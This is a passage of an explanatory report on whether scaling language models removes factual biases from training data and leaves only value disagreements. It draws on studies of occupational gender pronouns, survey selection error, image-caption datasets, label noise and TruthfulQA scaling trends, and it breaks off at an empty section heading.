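# Which Training-Data Biases Scale Corrects and Which Survive as Value Choices

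## What bias and scale mean, and the claim under test

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text, most of it written by people. That text contains mistakes, gaps, stereotypes and opinions, all of which can turn up in what the models produce. People often say that larger models and more data remove the factual errors, and that whatever bias remains comes from disagreement about values. These are two claims, and both depend on the words "scale" and "bias", which people use for several different things.

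### How developers make a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this during pretraining. Developers assemble a large body of text, called the training corpus, and run the model over it in batches. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The resulting model, called a base model, is good at continuing documents but unreliable at following requests. It may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer, because some documents, such as exam papers, are lists of questions.

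Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers requests. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows this process in OLMo 3, a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which one is treated as better than the other. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model on tasks where a program can check the answer. Some developers also train on written principles for how the model should behave.

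Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and 45 billion in post-training. Although post-training uses less than 1% as much text as pretraining, it shapes how the model answers nearly everyone who uses it.

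This makes it harder to say that a bias comes "from the training data". A skew in a chatbot's answers may come from the pretraining corpus, the far smaller post-training sets, or an interaction of the two. Gadhia and colleagues test what they describe as a common assumption, that post-training reduces the social biases a model picks up in pretraining. To compare the models, they had to prompt them differently, giving the base model the opening of a story to continue and the later versions a plain instruction to write one.

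### What "scale" can mean

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early systematic study of how models improve with size, distinguished three quantities: the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, and compute, meaning the total arithmetic that training takes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) relates them using the standard rule of thumb that pretraining compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, that is 6 × 7 billion × 5.93 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

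Doubling a model from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters and halving its training text would leave the training compute the same, but there is no reason to expect the same biases from a model with twice the capacity and half the evidence. The quantities also limit each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when the data is too small relative to the number of parameters, additional parameters stay undertrained. So the claim that "bigger models are less biased" means little unless we know which quantity grew and which ones stayed fixed. If the bigger model also went through different post-training, the comparison mixes the effects of scale and post-training.

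"More data" can also mean either a larger amount of data or a different mix. In June 2020 an image tool that sharpens blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the tool's training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, recounts the exchange as an example of a popular view among AI researchers that data or people are to blame for bias, never algorithms. But LeCun's remedy was to replace the data, whereas adding a million portraits from the same source would have left the proportions about the same.

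### Bias as deviation from a standard

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" to mean "deviation from a standard", which is an older and more neutral sense than the accusation it conveys in everyday English. An estimate is statistically biased when it departs from a statistical standard such as the true population value. A judgment is morally biased when it departs from a moral norm. A decision is legally biased when it departs from what the law requires, for instance by using prohibited information. A listener therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that a system is biased unless the speaker names the standard.

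The same thing can meet one standard and deviate from another. Danks and London's example is the gender make-up of professions. In their figures, women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the shares at 10.9% and 97.3% in 2025, when women were 47.1% of all employed people. Both professions deviate from the population. Deciding whether either also deviates from a moral standard requires a view about how jobs ought to be distributed, as well as facts about how people come to hold them. Danks and London add that the two gaps may not be equally informative, because there is a history of workplace discrimination against women but not against men.

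Sometimes no available option meets every standard. Suppose the law forbids an employer to use a variable that helps predict the outcome the employer cares about. An algorithm that uses the variable violates the legal standard, and one that ignores it makes statistically worse predictions. Danks and London call this a forced choice and point out that no algorithm can be "unbiased" in such a case. Developers may even want a statistical bias. For example, an algorithm that allocates health care will influence the population's future health, so its developers might train it on data that reflects the distribution they want rather than the existing one.

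Danks and London also sort biases by where they enter a system:

- Training data bias comes from data that does not fit the intended use. A self-driving car that learned only in Pittsburgh may be perfectly unbiased relative to Pittsburgh and badly biased relative to the United States.
- Algorithmic focus bias comes from which information the algorithm uses or ignores, as in the employer's forced choice.
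- Algorithmic processing bias lies in the computation itself, and is often deliberate. Engineers may accept a slightly skewed estimator because it is steadier on small samples.
- Transfer context bias appears when people use a system outside the setting it was built for, such as an American self-driving car on British roads.
- Interpretation bias is a mismatch between what an output means and what its user takes it to mean.

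More training data helps mainly with the first item in that list, and only when the new data covers what the old data missed. It does not stop users from misreading a correct output.

It also doesn't help when an unfair procedure uses accurate information. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in the 2020/21 school year. The boards hired teachers late, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, lost two weeks of school, even though every surname on the list was correct.

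### One sentence, three standards

Suppose a model receives the words "the nurse said that" and continues with "she". Is the output biased?

One standard is the corpus, which means counting how often "she" follows such phrases in the training text. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) describes a simple version of this method, which counts the sentences in the datasets behind several early language models where an occupation word appears with a male pronoun, a female pronoun or "they". The count is rough, because a "she" in the same sentence may refer to the patient. Still, if "she" followed such phrases nine times out of ten, a model that gave it a probability of 90% would match its corpus.

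Another standard is the makeup of the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.5 million registered nurses in the United States in 2025, and 87.3% of them were women. By that measure, "she" is the right guess about seven times in eight. That rate applies only to that country and year, which is the Pittsburgh problem again, and a novel set in an army field hospital would need a different one.

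These two standards differ for some jobs, because text does not always match real life. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compared labour statistics with a large set of gender counts from web news. Women were 38.5% of American managers but 5.18% of the managers mentioned in the text, and the text understated women's share in most of the occupations examined.

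How people write about gender also has its own patterns, so a model can match its corpus closely and still be wrong about the workforce. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) searched Reddit and Wikipedia for job titles with "male" or "female" attached. It found little sign that writers mention gender when it is surprising, as people mention the colour of a banana when it is blue. On Reddit, writers used both adjectives more often for occupations in which women are the majority, with a correlation of 0.49 between women's share of a job and how often its gender was mentioned.

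Most nurses are women, so a single "she" may well be correct and can't misstate the workforce, but a model that writes "she" every time does misstate it, because it leaves out the roughly 450,000 registered nurses who are men. Rudinger and colleagues explain that a system that has to make a discrete choice can turn a difference in percentages into an absolute one.

The remaining standard is moral, and concerns whether the model should write "she" at all. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) measures the alternatives by recording how often each of 22 models produces "he", "she" or "they" when it completes neutral sentences about occupations. "She" describes the most likely case and reads naturally in a story, where "they" might leave a reader wondering how many people are speaking. But in a tool that drafts recruitment advertisements or school worksheets, the same habit presents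 nurses as women to many readers, some of them choosing a career. People who accept every figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics could still disagree about whether the model should write "she", and the answer may well differ between the story and the advertisement.

Tests of bias depend on a choice of standard, which the reader has to look for. The WinoBias test comes from another 2018 paper with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It measures how well systems work out whom a pronoun refers to, and it uses labour statistics to define stereotypes. Because 90% of nurses in its figures are women, linking "nurse" to "she" is "pro-stereotypical". The test has equal numbers of correct answers with male and female pronouns. A system that relied on the true workforce share would do worse on the male nurses, and the test would count the difference as bias. That is reasonable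 here, since each sentence has a correct answer that can't be worked out from the workforce share. But a poor score on such a test is not evidence of a false belief about nursing.

### The claim in two halves

The claim under test has two parts. The first is that scale removes biases that are factual errors, with a model's output becoming more accurate as parameters, data or compute grow. The second is that the remaining biases are a matter of values, so people who still object to the output disagree with the model's makers about what a model should do, not about any fact.

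The first half of the claim fails if some kind of factual error persists or grows with scale. The second half, as stated, would then fail too, because the remaining biases would include errors as well as value choices. A weaker version could still hold for questions the model already answers accurately. "A matter of values" also suggests that somebody chose the values. A model's leanings might shift as it grows without anyone deciding they should, which would be a problem for the claim even if the model got every fact right.

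"Factual error" is too broad a category to test in one go. The biases that matter here differ in what the corpus has to say about them:

- Random mistakes are errors such as a wrong date in one document, which other documents contradict.
- Shared misconceptions are falsehoods that many people repeat in much the same form, like the idea that humans use only a tenth of their brains.
- Unsaid facts are things too obvious to write down. Speakers rarely call a banana yellow.
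- Stereotypes link social groups to jobs or traits. They may invent a difference, exaggerate a real one or match it.
- Opinions are political and moral views. Surveys can show whether a model's views resemble those of some population, but not whether the views are correct.

If the claim is right, scale will reduce the random mistakes, the misconceptions and the gaps left by unsaid facts, but opinions will remain. Stereotypes can be partly false and partly accurate, so the claim implies that the false part should fade as models improve and the accurate part should remain for people to argue over. "The nurse said that she" belongs mostly to the accurate part, which makes it a harder example than a plainly false generalisation.

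Developers have to act on some answer to this question, even if they haven't thought about it. Correcting a bias by hand wastes months of work if the next, larger model would have removed it anyway. If scale won't remove the bias, users are left with it while developers wait for the larger model. When the issue is a choice of values, training on more of the same kind of text leaves the decision to whoever happened to write that text. Someone could instead write down a rule, such as using "they" for people whose gender the user has not given, and defend it in public. Danks and London argue that questions of this kind "cannot be entirely answered using technology", and that the remedy need not be in the algorithm, because the people or systems that use its output can also adjust for a known bias.

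A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat a factual error as a difference in values. It may then write a policy about the error, or train the model to decline the question, when better data would have let the model answer correctly.

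## What training on more data moves a model toward

Pretraining lowers cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the model predicts its corpus. The world affects this measure only through what people have written. A model with more parameters or more training text therefore gets better at predicting writing, but it gets better at describing the world only to the extent that the writing describes it accurately.

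### What the loss measures

Write q for the corpus, meaning how often each continuation follows a given stretch of text, and p for the probabilities that the model assigns. The cross-entropy is H(q,p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x), summed over the possible continuations x. Adding and subtracting the log of q splits it in two:

H(q,p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term, the entropy of the corpus H(q), measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows exactly how often each continuation occurs. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), is the extra loss from predicting with p when the text follows q. It is zero only if p and q match. Training on a given corpus can't change H(q), so it can lower the loss only by shrinking the second term.

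In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the loss on images, video and mathematics problems fell toward a constant as they increased parameters or compute. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking remainder as the KL divergence. For language they couldn't estimate the constant, but in their fitted curve the loss falls about 15% with each tenfold increase in parameters. They write the entropy as S(True), where "True" refers to the distribution the data came from, whether or not the sentences in it are true.

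A model with a smaller KL term often gets more facts right. Henighan and colleagues asked models of the GPT-3 family to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest put no significant probability on the right names, larger ones favoured George Washington for both, and still larger ones answered both correctly. Writers mostly get the presidents right, so models that fit the text better also answered more accurately. If the corpus had consistently named the wrong man, the loss would have fallen in the same way as the models learned the error.

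The world's distribution, w, appears in neither term, so minimizing the loss doesn't shrink the gap between q and w. Henighan and colleagues give the equivalent result for images. If a model is trained on one collection of web images and tested on ImageNet, a different collection, then with unlimited data and parameters its loss on ImageNet should approach the entropy of ImageNet plus the KL divergence between the two collections. The divergence depends only on the two collections, so a larger model can't reduce it.

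### The optician example

In an invented example, 60% of opticians are women, but writers follow "the optician said that" with "she" 75% of the time and, for simplicity, "he" the rest of the time. A weak model that has learned nothing about opticians might give each pronoun a probability of 50%. The table shows the average loss in bits, first on the corpus and then on pronouns that match real opticians. Predicting a fair coin flip gives a loss of one bit.

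| Probability given to "she" | Loss on the corpus | Loss on real opticians |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (weak model) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% (matches the workforce) | 0.883 | 0.971 |
| 75% (matches the corpus) | 0.811 | 1.049 |

Training pulls the model from 50% past the correct figure and toward 75%. It doesn't stop at 60% because predicting 75% gives a lower loss on the corpus. By the end, the model's predictions for real opticians are slightly worse than a coin flip. That outcome depends on the starting point. A weak model that began at 20%, perhaps because "he" is more common in the corpus as a whole, would have ended up much closer to the workforce figure than it started.

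The way a program picks words from the probabilities can add a further error. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probability, 75% of the opticians in its stories will be women. If it always takes the most likely word, all of them will be, and this would happen even with a model that matched the workforce exactly, at 60%. Rudinger and colleagues described this jump from a difference in percentages to an absolute one, and a better fit to the corpus doesn't prevent it.

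### Asking for a particular source

The kinds of writing in a corpus don't all have the same bias. Suppose a quarter of the sentences about opticians come from professional registers and interviews, where the pronoun is "she" 60% of the time. The rest come from fiction and advertisements, where it is "she" 80% of the time. Together they give the 75% in the example.

A model that can tell these sources apart doesn't have to average them. *Steerable by Design* (2026) sets out the idea with Wikipedia and Reddit as the two sources:

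p(next word | context) = Σ p(next word | context, source) × p(source | context)

The sum is over the sources. When the prompt gives no clue about the source, the model gives factual writing a weight of one quarter, and the probability of "she" is 75%. If starting the prompt with "according to labour statistics" raises that weight to 95%, the probability falls to 61%. A capable model could also state the 60% figure directly if asked, since statistical reports print such numbers.

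Pretraining favors learning the distinction because using the source to predict pronouns lowers the loss from 0.811 to 0.784 bits per pronoun. The reduction is small and the word is uncommon, so a small model is likely to miss the pattern. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes scaling as a process in which models learn progressively rarer patterns in the data as they grow. If that is right, a larger model is more likely to learn the 60% and the 75% separately, which gives some support to the factual half of the claim under test even where the corpus is skewed.

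Developers can label training documents by source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters trained with each document's web address in front of it. A suitable address at the start of a prompt could then steer their output. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from the wording of the addresses. Such grouping doesn't identify which sources are accurate. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), which covers only models of 1.5 billion parameters, also found that models trained with such context were easier to steer, and warns that people could use this to produce untruthful text.

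The prompt also can't recover a figure that no document contains. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates uncertainty that more context could remove from uncertainty that comes from subjective judgement, and puts factual questions in the first group. On this account, the remedy for a missing labour statistic is a program that fetches the table and adds it to the prompt, since more parameters alone won't supply it. A user who only asks for a story about an optician has not mentioned labour statistics, so the 75% still applies.

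### Sampling error and selection error

People who expect more data to correct a bias are often thinking of sampling error, the chance difference between a finite sample and the process that produced it. If "she" appears in 75% of sentences about opticians from certain kinds of sources, twelve of those sentences might contain it five times or eleven times by luck, but a million would come very close to 75%. More text of the same kind doesn't reduce selection error, which is the difference between the process that produces the text and the world. That error depends on who writes and whom they write about.

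Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error when someone uses the average of a sample of n people to estimate the average of a population of N:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of whatever is being measured, so it reflects how much people differ. The middle factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample. Meng's data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's value and whether the sample includes that person.

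The formula follows from marking each person with R, which is 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if they aren't. The sample average is the population average of R times the value, divided by the average of R, which is the sampled fraction f = n/N. Subtracting the population average of the value leaves the covariance between R and the value, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, here ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives ρ × σ × √((N − n)/n), since (1 − f)/f equals (N − n)/n. The algebra holds however the sample came about, provided the recorded values are correct.

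Random sampling keeps the correlation ρ at around 1/√N, small enough to cancel the effect of a large population. When people select themselves, ρ can be larger. Using a large survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. In a sample of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, that correlation produces an error of about 2.5 percentage points (0.005 × √99 × 0.5), the same as the typical error of a random sample of 400.

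COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check large surveys against official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined three surveys from the first half of 2021. One, which the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. According to Harvard (2021), that survey's estimate of the share of American adults with at least one dose was 70% by the end of May, when the official figure was 53%. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses per round, but its margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

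For the Facebook survey, with N at about 255 million adults, Meng's formula puts ρ at roughly 0.01. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April its weekly responses were worth fewer than 10 from a simple random sample. The whole 17-point error would follow if vaccinated adults were about twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated ones. In that case ten times as many responses would still average 70%. (The formula would still hold, because ρ would rise as the missing share of the population fell.)

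The Facebook survey's error came partly from under-representing adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. Even after weighting, their share was nearly 20 points too low. But the Census Bureau's survey did adjust for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high, so correcting the known imbalances was not enough. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where errors averaged 37% in a survey with a median of 25,000 responses, against 14% in one with 2,700.

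Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, dispute the conclusion but not the 17-point error. In *Big data, big problems*, they argue that they designed the survey to spot trends and compare places, which a survey can do well if its bias stays roughly constant. By early May, its ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match its ranking, far more than ten. They also point out that ρ, when calculated from the error, includes the effect of mistakes in people's answers as well as gaps in who answered.

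Meng's formula describes the error in a survey average. It doesn't predict a language model's error, partly because a model can learn to separate good sources from bad ones. But as with surveys, the amount of text is a poor guide to its accuracy. Reinhart and Tibshirani's point also applies, since a corpus that overstated women's share of every occupation by a similar margin would give wrong percentages but could still rank the occupations correctly.

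### When a model exaggerates its data

A model that fits the corpus reproduces its 75%, but models can also overshoot that figure. Bias amplification means that a model shows a stronger group association than its training data contains. Always choosing the most likely word can cause it.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied the effect in small image classifiers, where they could control the bias exactly. They randomly assigned the categories of a standard image set to a "positive" or a "negative" class. They then inverted some pictures, as in a photographic negative, and treated inverted and ordinary pictures as two social groups. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the pictures in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class. Whether a picture was inverted had no bearing on what it showed, but a model could easily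 use it to guess the label.

Hall and colleagues trained the same 110-layer network on subsets ranging from a tenth of the training pictures to all of them, keeping the number of parameter updates equal. Accuracy rose steadily with more pictures. Amplification was low for very small training sets, higher for medium-sized ones, and lower again for large ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that the models with the least data memorised quirks of their few examples and did not learn the bias, so they could not amplify it. Once a model had enough data to learn the bias, more data helped it learn what the pictures showed and rely less on the easy clue.

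The number of parameters had a different effect. Amplification was high in networks too small to use much besides the easy clue, lowest in medium-sized ones, and higher again in the largest. It was also strongest early in training.

These results partly support the claim that more data corrects bias, since the exaggeration shrank. But Hall and colleagues define zero amplification as predictions exactly as biased as the labels, so eliminating amplification in the optician example means going from 100% back to 75%. The networks were also tiny by today's standards and sorted pictures into just two classes, and the researchers list language modelling among the cases that still needed testing.

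### A larger scrape is a different corpus

All of this assumes that q stays the same as the amount of text grows. In practice, developers who want much more data have to collect from new sources or accept material they previously rejected, which changes q. The change may bring q closer to the world or take it further away.

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two public collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M with 400 million pairs and LAION-2B-en with 2.3 billion. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and used a program to detect hateful language in them. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% of those from the larger. That is 46 more in every 100,000, a small difference but well outside sampling error.

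They suggest two explanations. The larger collection may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. Its makers had also loosened their filter, which drops a pair when a model scores the caption as a poor match for the picture, by lowering the minimum score from 0.3 for the first collection to 0.28. Either would mean that the larger collection differs in the kind of data it contains, as well as in size.

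Birhane and colleagues then tested CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image. Two of them had the same design and 428 million parameters, but each was trained on a different collection. The test used 597 standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database, with neutral expressions, plain backgrounds and identical grey T-shirts. For each face, the model chose among eight labels. One was "human being", and the other seven, including "criminal", "thief" and "gorilla", came from an earlier OpenAI test.

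The model trained on the smaller collection labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal", and the model trained on the larger one labelled 77.4%. For Black women the share rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. Across all the faces, the share labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the usual measure of progress, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%. A portrait is no evidence of a criminal record, so this is an error whatever one's values, and it got worse with more data.

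The size of the jump partly reflects the test. The model must choose one of eight labels and can't decline, and counting only its top choice exaggerates changes in its scores, just as counting only the most likely pronoun does. The average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces roughly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65, while "criminal" became the top choice more than five times as often. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, a different caption template or a different model design could reverse the result. They also could not control training details such as the number of passes through the data.

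*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that Birhane and others extended the comparison to 14 models in 2024. For some large models, training on the larger dataset raised the probability of the "criminal" label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. For some smaller models, it lowered the probability. The effect of more data therefore depended on the number of parameters, so the 2023 result can't be generalized to all CLIP models. The same paper describes another comparison, in which moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs doubled the models' gender skew.

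None of these comparisons separates the amount of data from its makeup. One way to separate them would be to train the same model architecture on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en and again on the whole collection. If the "criminal" labels were already common after the smaller run, the cause would be what the dataset's makers had included.

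## Random mistakes and shared misconceptions

Even when a corpus's mix of sources stays the same, some errors are easier to learn than others. Random mistakes, such as different wrong dates for the same battle, share no pattern that would help a model predict the next one, so it can reproduce them only by memorising each case. The misconception that people use only a tenth of their brains takes the same form every time, so a model can learn it as easily as a true statement that people repeat equally often.

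### Why scattered errors cancel

In an extreme example from image classification, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still got more than 90% of test digits right. Random labels fall evenly across the ten digits, so among 101 pictures of a seven, the label "7" appears about 11 times and every other digit about 10 times. The networks needed more data to find that small lead as the noise increased.

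Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that when label errors are spread evenly over K classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy with enough data, provided that fewer than (K−1)/K of the labels are wrong. With ten classes the limit is 90%, just above the roughly 89% of labels that are wrong in the digit example. With two classes it is 50%. A misconception with one fixed form resembles the two-class case because all the errors support the same wrong answer, so a network favors the misconception once it is more common than the truth.

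These results concern a classifier's top choice. A language model that matched the distribution of the digit labels perfectly would give the correct answer, "7", a probability of only 11%, so sampling from it would mostly produce errors. Whether language models do better, by giving true statements more probability than their frequency in the corpus, is a separate question.

### Two answers to every problem

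Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, all the errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Since correct and wrong solutions were equally common, any advantage for the correct ones had to come from the structure of the errors.

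For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written, an average of 12 in the random corpus, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score exactly 50%, no matter how many wrong solutions were on the list. The table also gives the usual pairwise score, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to the one wrong solution in the corpus.

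| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise score, random errors | Correct share, false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a nine-point advantage over random errors, but it had no advantage over the false rules at any model size. The shares just below 50% in the last column mostly reflect length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

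The small models had very low shares because they put a lot of probability on solutions that never appeared in training, not because they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. In a second corpus from a different generator, correct solutions already had an advantage over random errors at 12 million parameters, with a share of 57.6%, which rose to 59.4% at 86 million.

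The pairwise test makes the model appear to favour the truth much more strongly because it ignores how the wrong answers split their probability. Suppose a problem has ten equally likely wrong solutions. A model that matches the corpus gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so it wins every pairwise comparison without favouring the truth. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score was 37.4 points above chance, about four times the advantage on the share measure.

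The ratio of correct to wrong solutions also mattered. With four random errors for every correct solution, the share fell to 36.1%, still well above the 20% of the corpus that was correct. Correct solutions had no such advantage over a false rule. When solutions that followed the false rule outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, the model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. The pairwise score is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

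### Predictability and compression

Krestnikov began with the idea that models learn true answers over false ones because true answers compress better. One rule for multiplication takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. If so, a false rule should compete less well with the true one the more constants it requires. Krestnikov tested this with a false rule that added an offset to the result of each multiplication, using offsets from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries.

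The results seemed to fit the compression explanation only when the correct solution was compared with a single wrong one. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% with one offset to 71.8% with 64, but its share against every wrong solution the table allowed fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models had not learned the larger tables. They spread their probability over several offsets, so a comparison with only one of them overstated the models' preference for the correct solution. An experiment with up to ten competing false rules had the same problem, with the pairwise score rising from 47% to 90% while the share against all the alternatives fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Krestnikov concludes that neither experiment confirmed compression as the mechanism.

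Predictable errors did lower the correct share. In a further test, Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied how each problem's error in the corpus was chosen from a set of possible wrong solutions. The correct share was 53% to 57% when the choice was random or depended on a calculation that the models failed to learn. It fell to between 43% and 45% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a rule the models could learn.

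That doesn't show that the models adopted the false rule. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had a 65.1% share when compared only with the error that the digit selected. The lower share might mean that the models became less confident in the correct solution generally, and Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The table with a single offset was an exception to the rule that consistent errors go uncorrected. Its false rule was consistent, yet the correct share against it was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule altered only the first multiplication and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception, so it remains open which features of a false rule keep a model from favoring the truth.

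The trend with model size is the result that least fits the claim under test. As parameters increased sevenfold, from 418 million to 3.08 billion, the share against random errors stayed between 54.5% and 56.8% with no upward trend, so the larger models were no better at discounting errors. However, all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones and were trained on one kind of mathematical text. Ordinary prose gave a similar result for consistent errors. Models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs alongside copies with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", rated the original as more likely in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

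### Popular falsehoods in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. The questions cover health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "no comment" passes.

GPT-3 gave fewer truthful answers as its number of parameters grew: 37.0% at 350 million, 31.9% at 1.3 billion, 23.6% at 6.7 billion and 20.4% at 175 billion. A person with internet access scored 94%. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those, so the phrasing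 of the questions is unlikely to explain the decline.

Part of the decline came from counting small models' uninformative answers as true. Between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, the proportion of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14.2% to 18.2%. Misconceptions mostly replaced the vague answers, and the proportion of informative but false answers rose from about 58% to 79%.

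The choice of questions exaggerated the decline as well. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them after discarding any candidates that the 175-billion-parameter model consistently got right. On the other 380, the average truth score fell less, from 0.378 to 0.284. But truthfulness also fell in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were not used to select questions, from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion.

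### How the trend reversed

By 2023 the trend had reversed. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports that the share of truthful answers from the base versions of LLaMA, Meta's model family, rose from 26.4% at 7 billion parameters to 45.2% at 65 billion. The share that were both true and informative rose from 23.6% to 31.2%. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) lists higher figures for the same measure and models, rising from 29% to 53% with size, so the level depends on how researchers run the test.

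Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as the number of parameters grew, up to a certain size, and then rose. Amin puts the turning point at about 120 million parameters for OPT, 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, which had more carefully selected training data, showed no dip. The turning points are rough estimates. Pythia's confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and Falcon has only three models. Amin also acknowledges that Qwen3 differed from its predecessor in more than its data. Still, the turning points vary about sixtyfold, which makes it hard to attribute the reversal to the number of parameters alone.

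Post-training had a larger effect than size, although the effect depended on the training data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reports that fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared raised its truthful answers from 45.2% to 76.6%, while fine-tuning it on a mix of datasets written by people lowered them to 42.2%. GPT-4 scored 82.7% on the same test.

In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 follow-up, Lin and colleagues confirm that base models now tend to improve with size, but report that these models score well below chat models of similar general ability. They judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, to be close to human level on a new version with two choices per question. Their earlier straight-line projection from the multiple-choice scores of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human preferences, put a model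 with 10²⁰ parameters at only 48%, though they expected faster progress than that.

### What a high score means now

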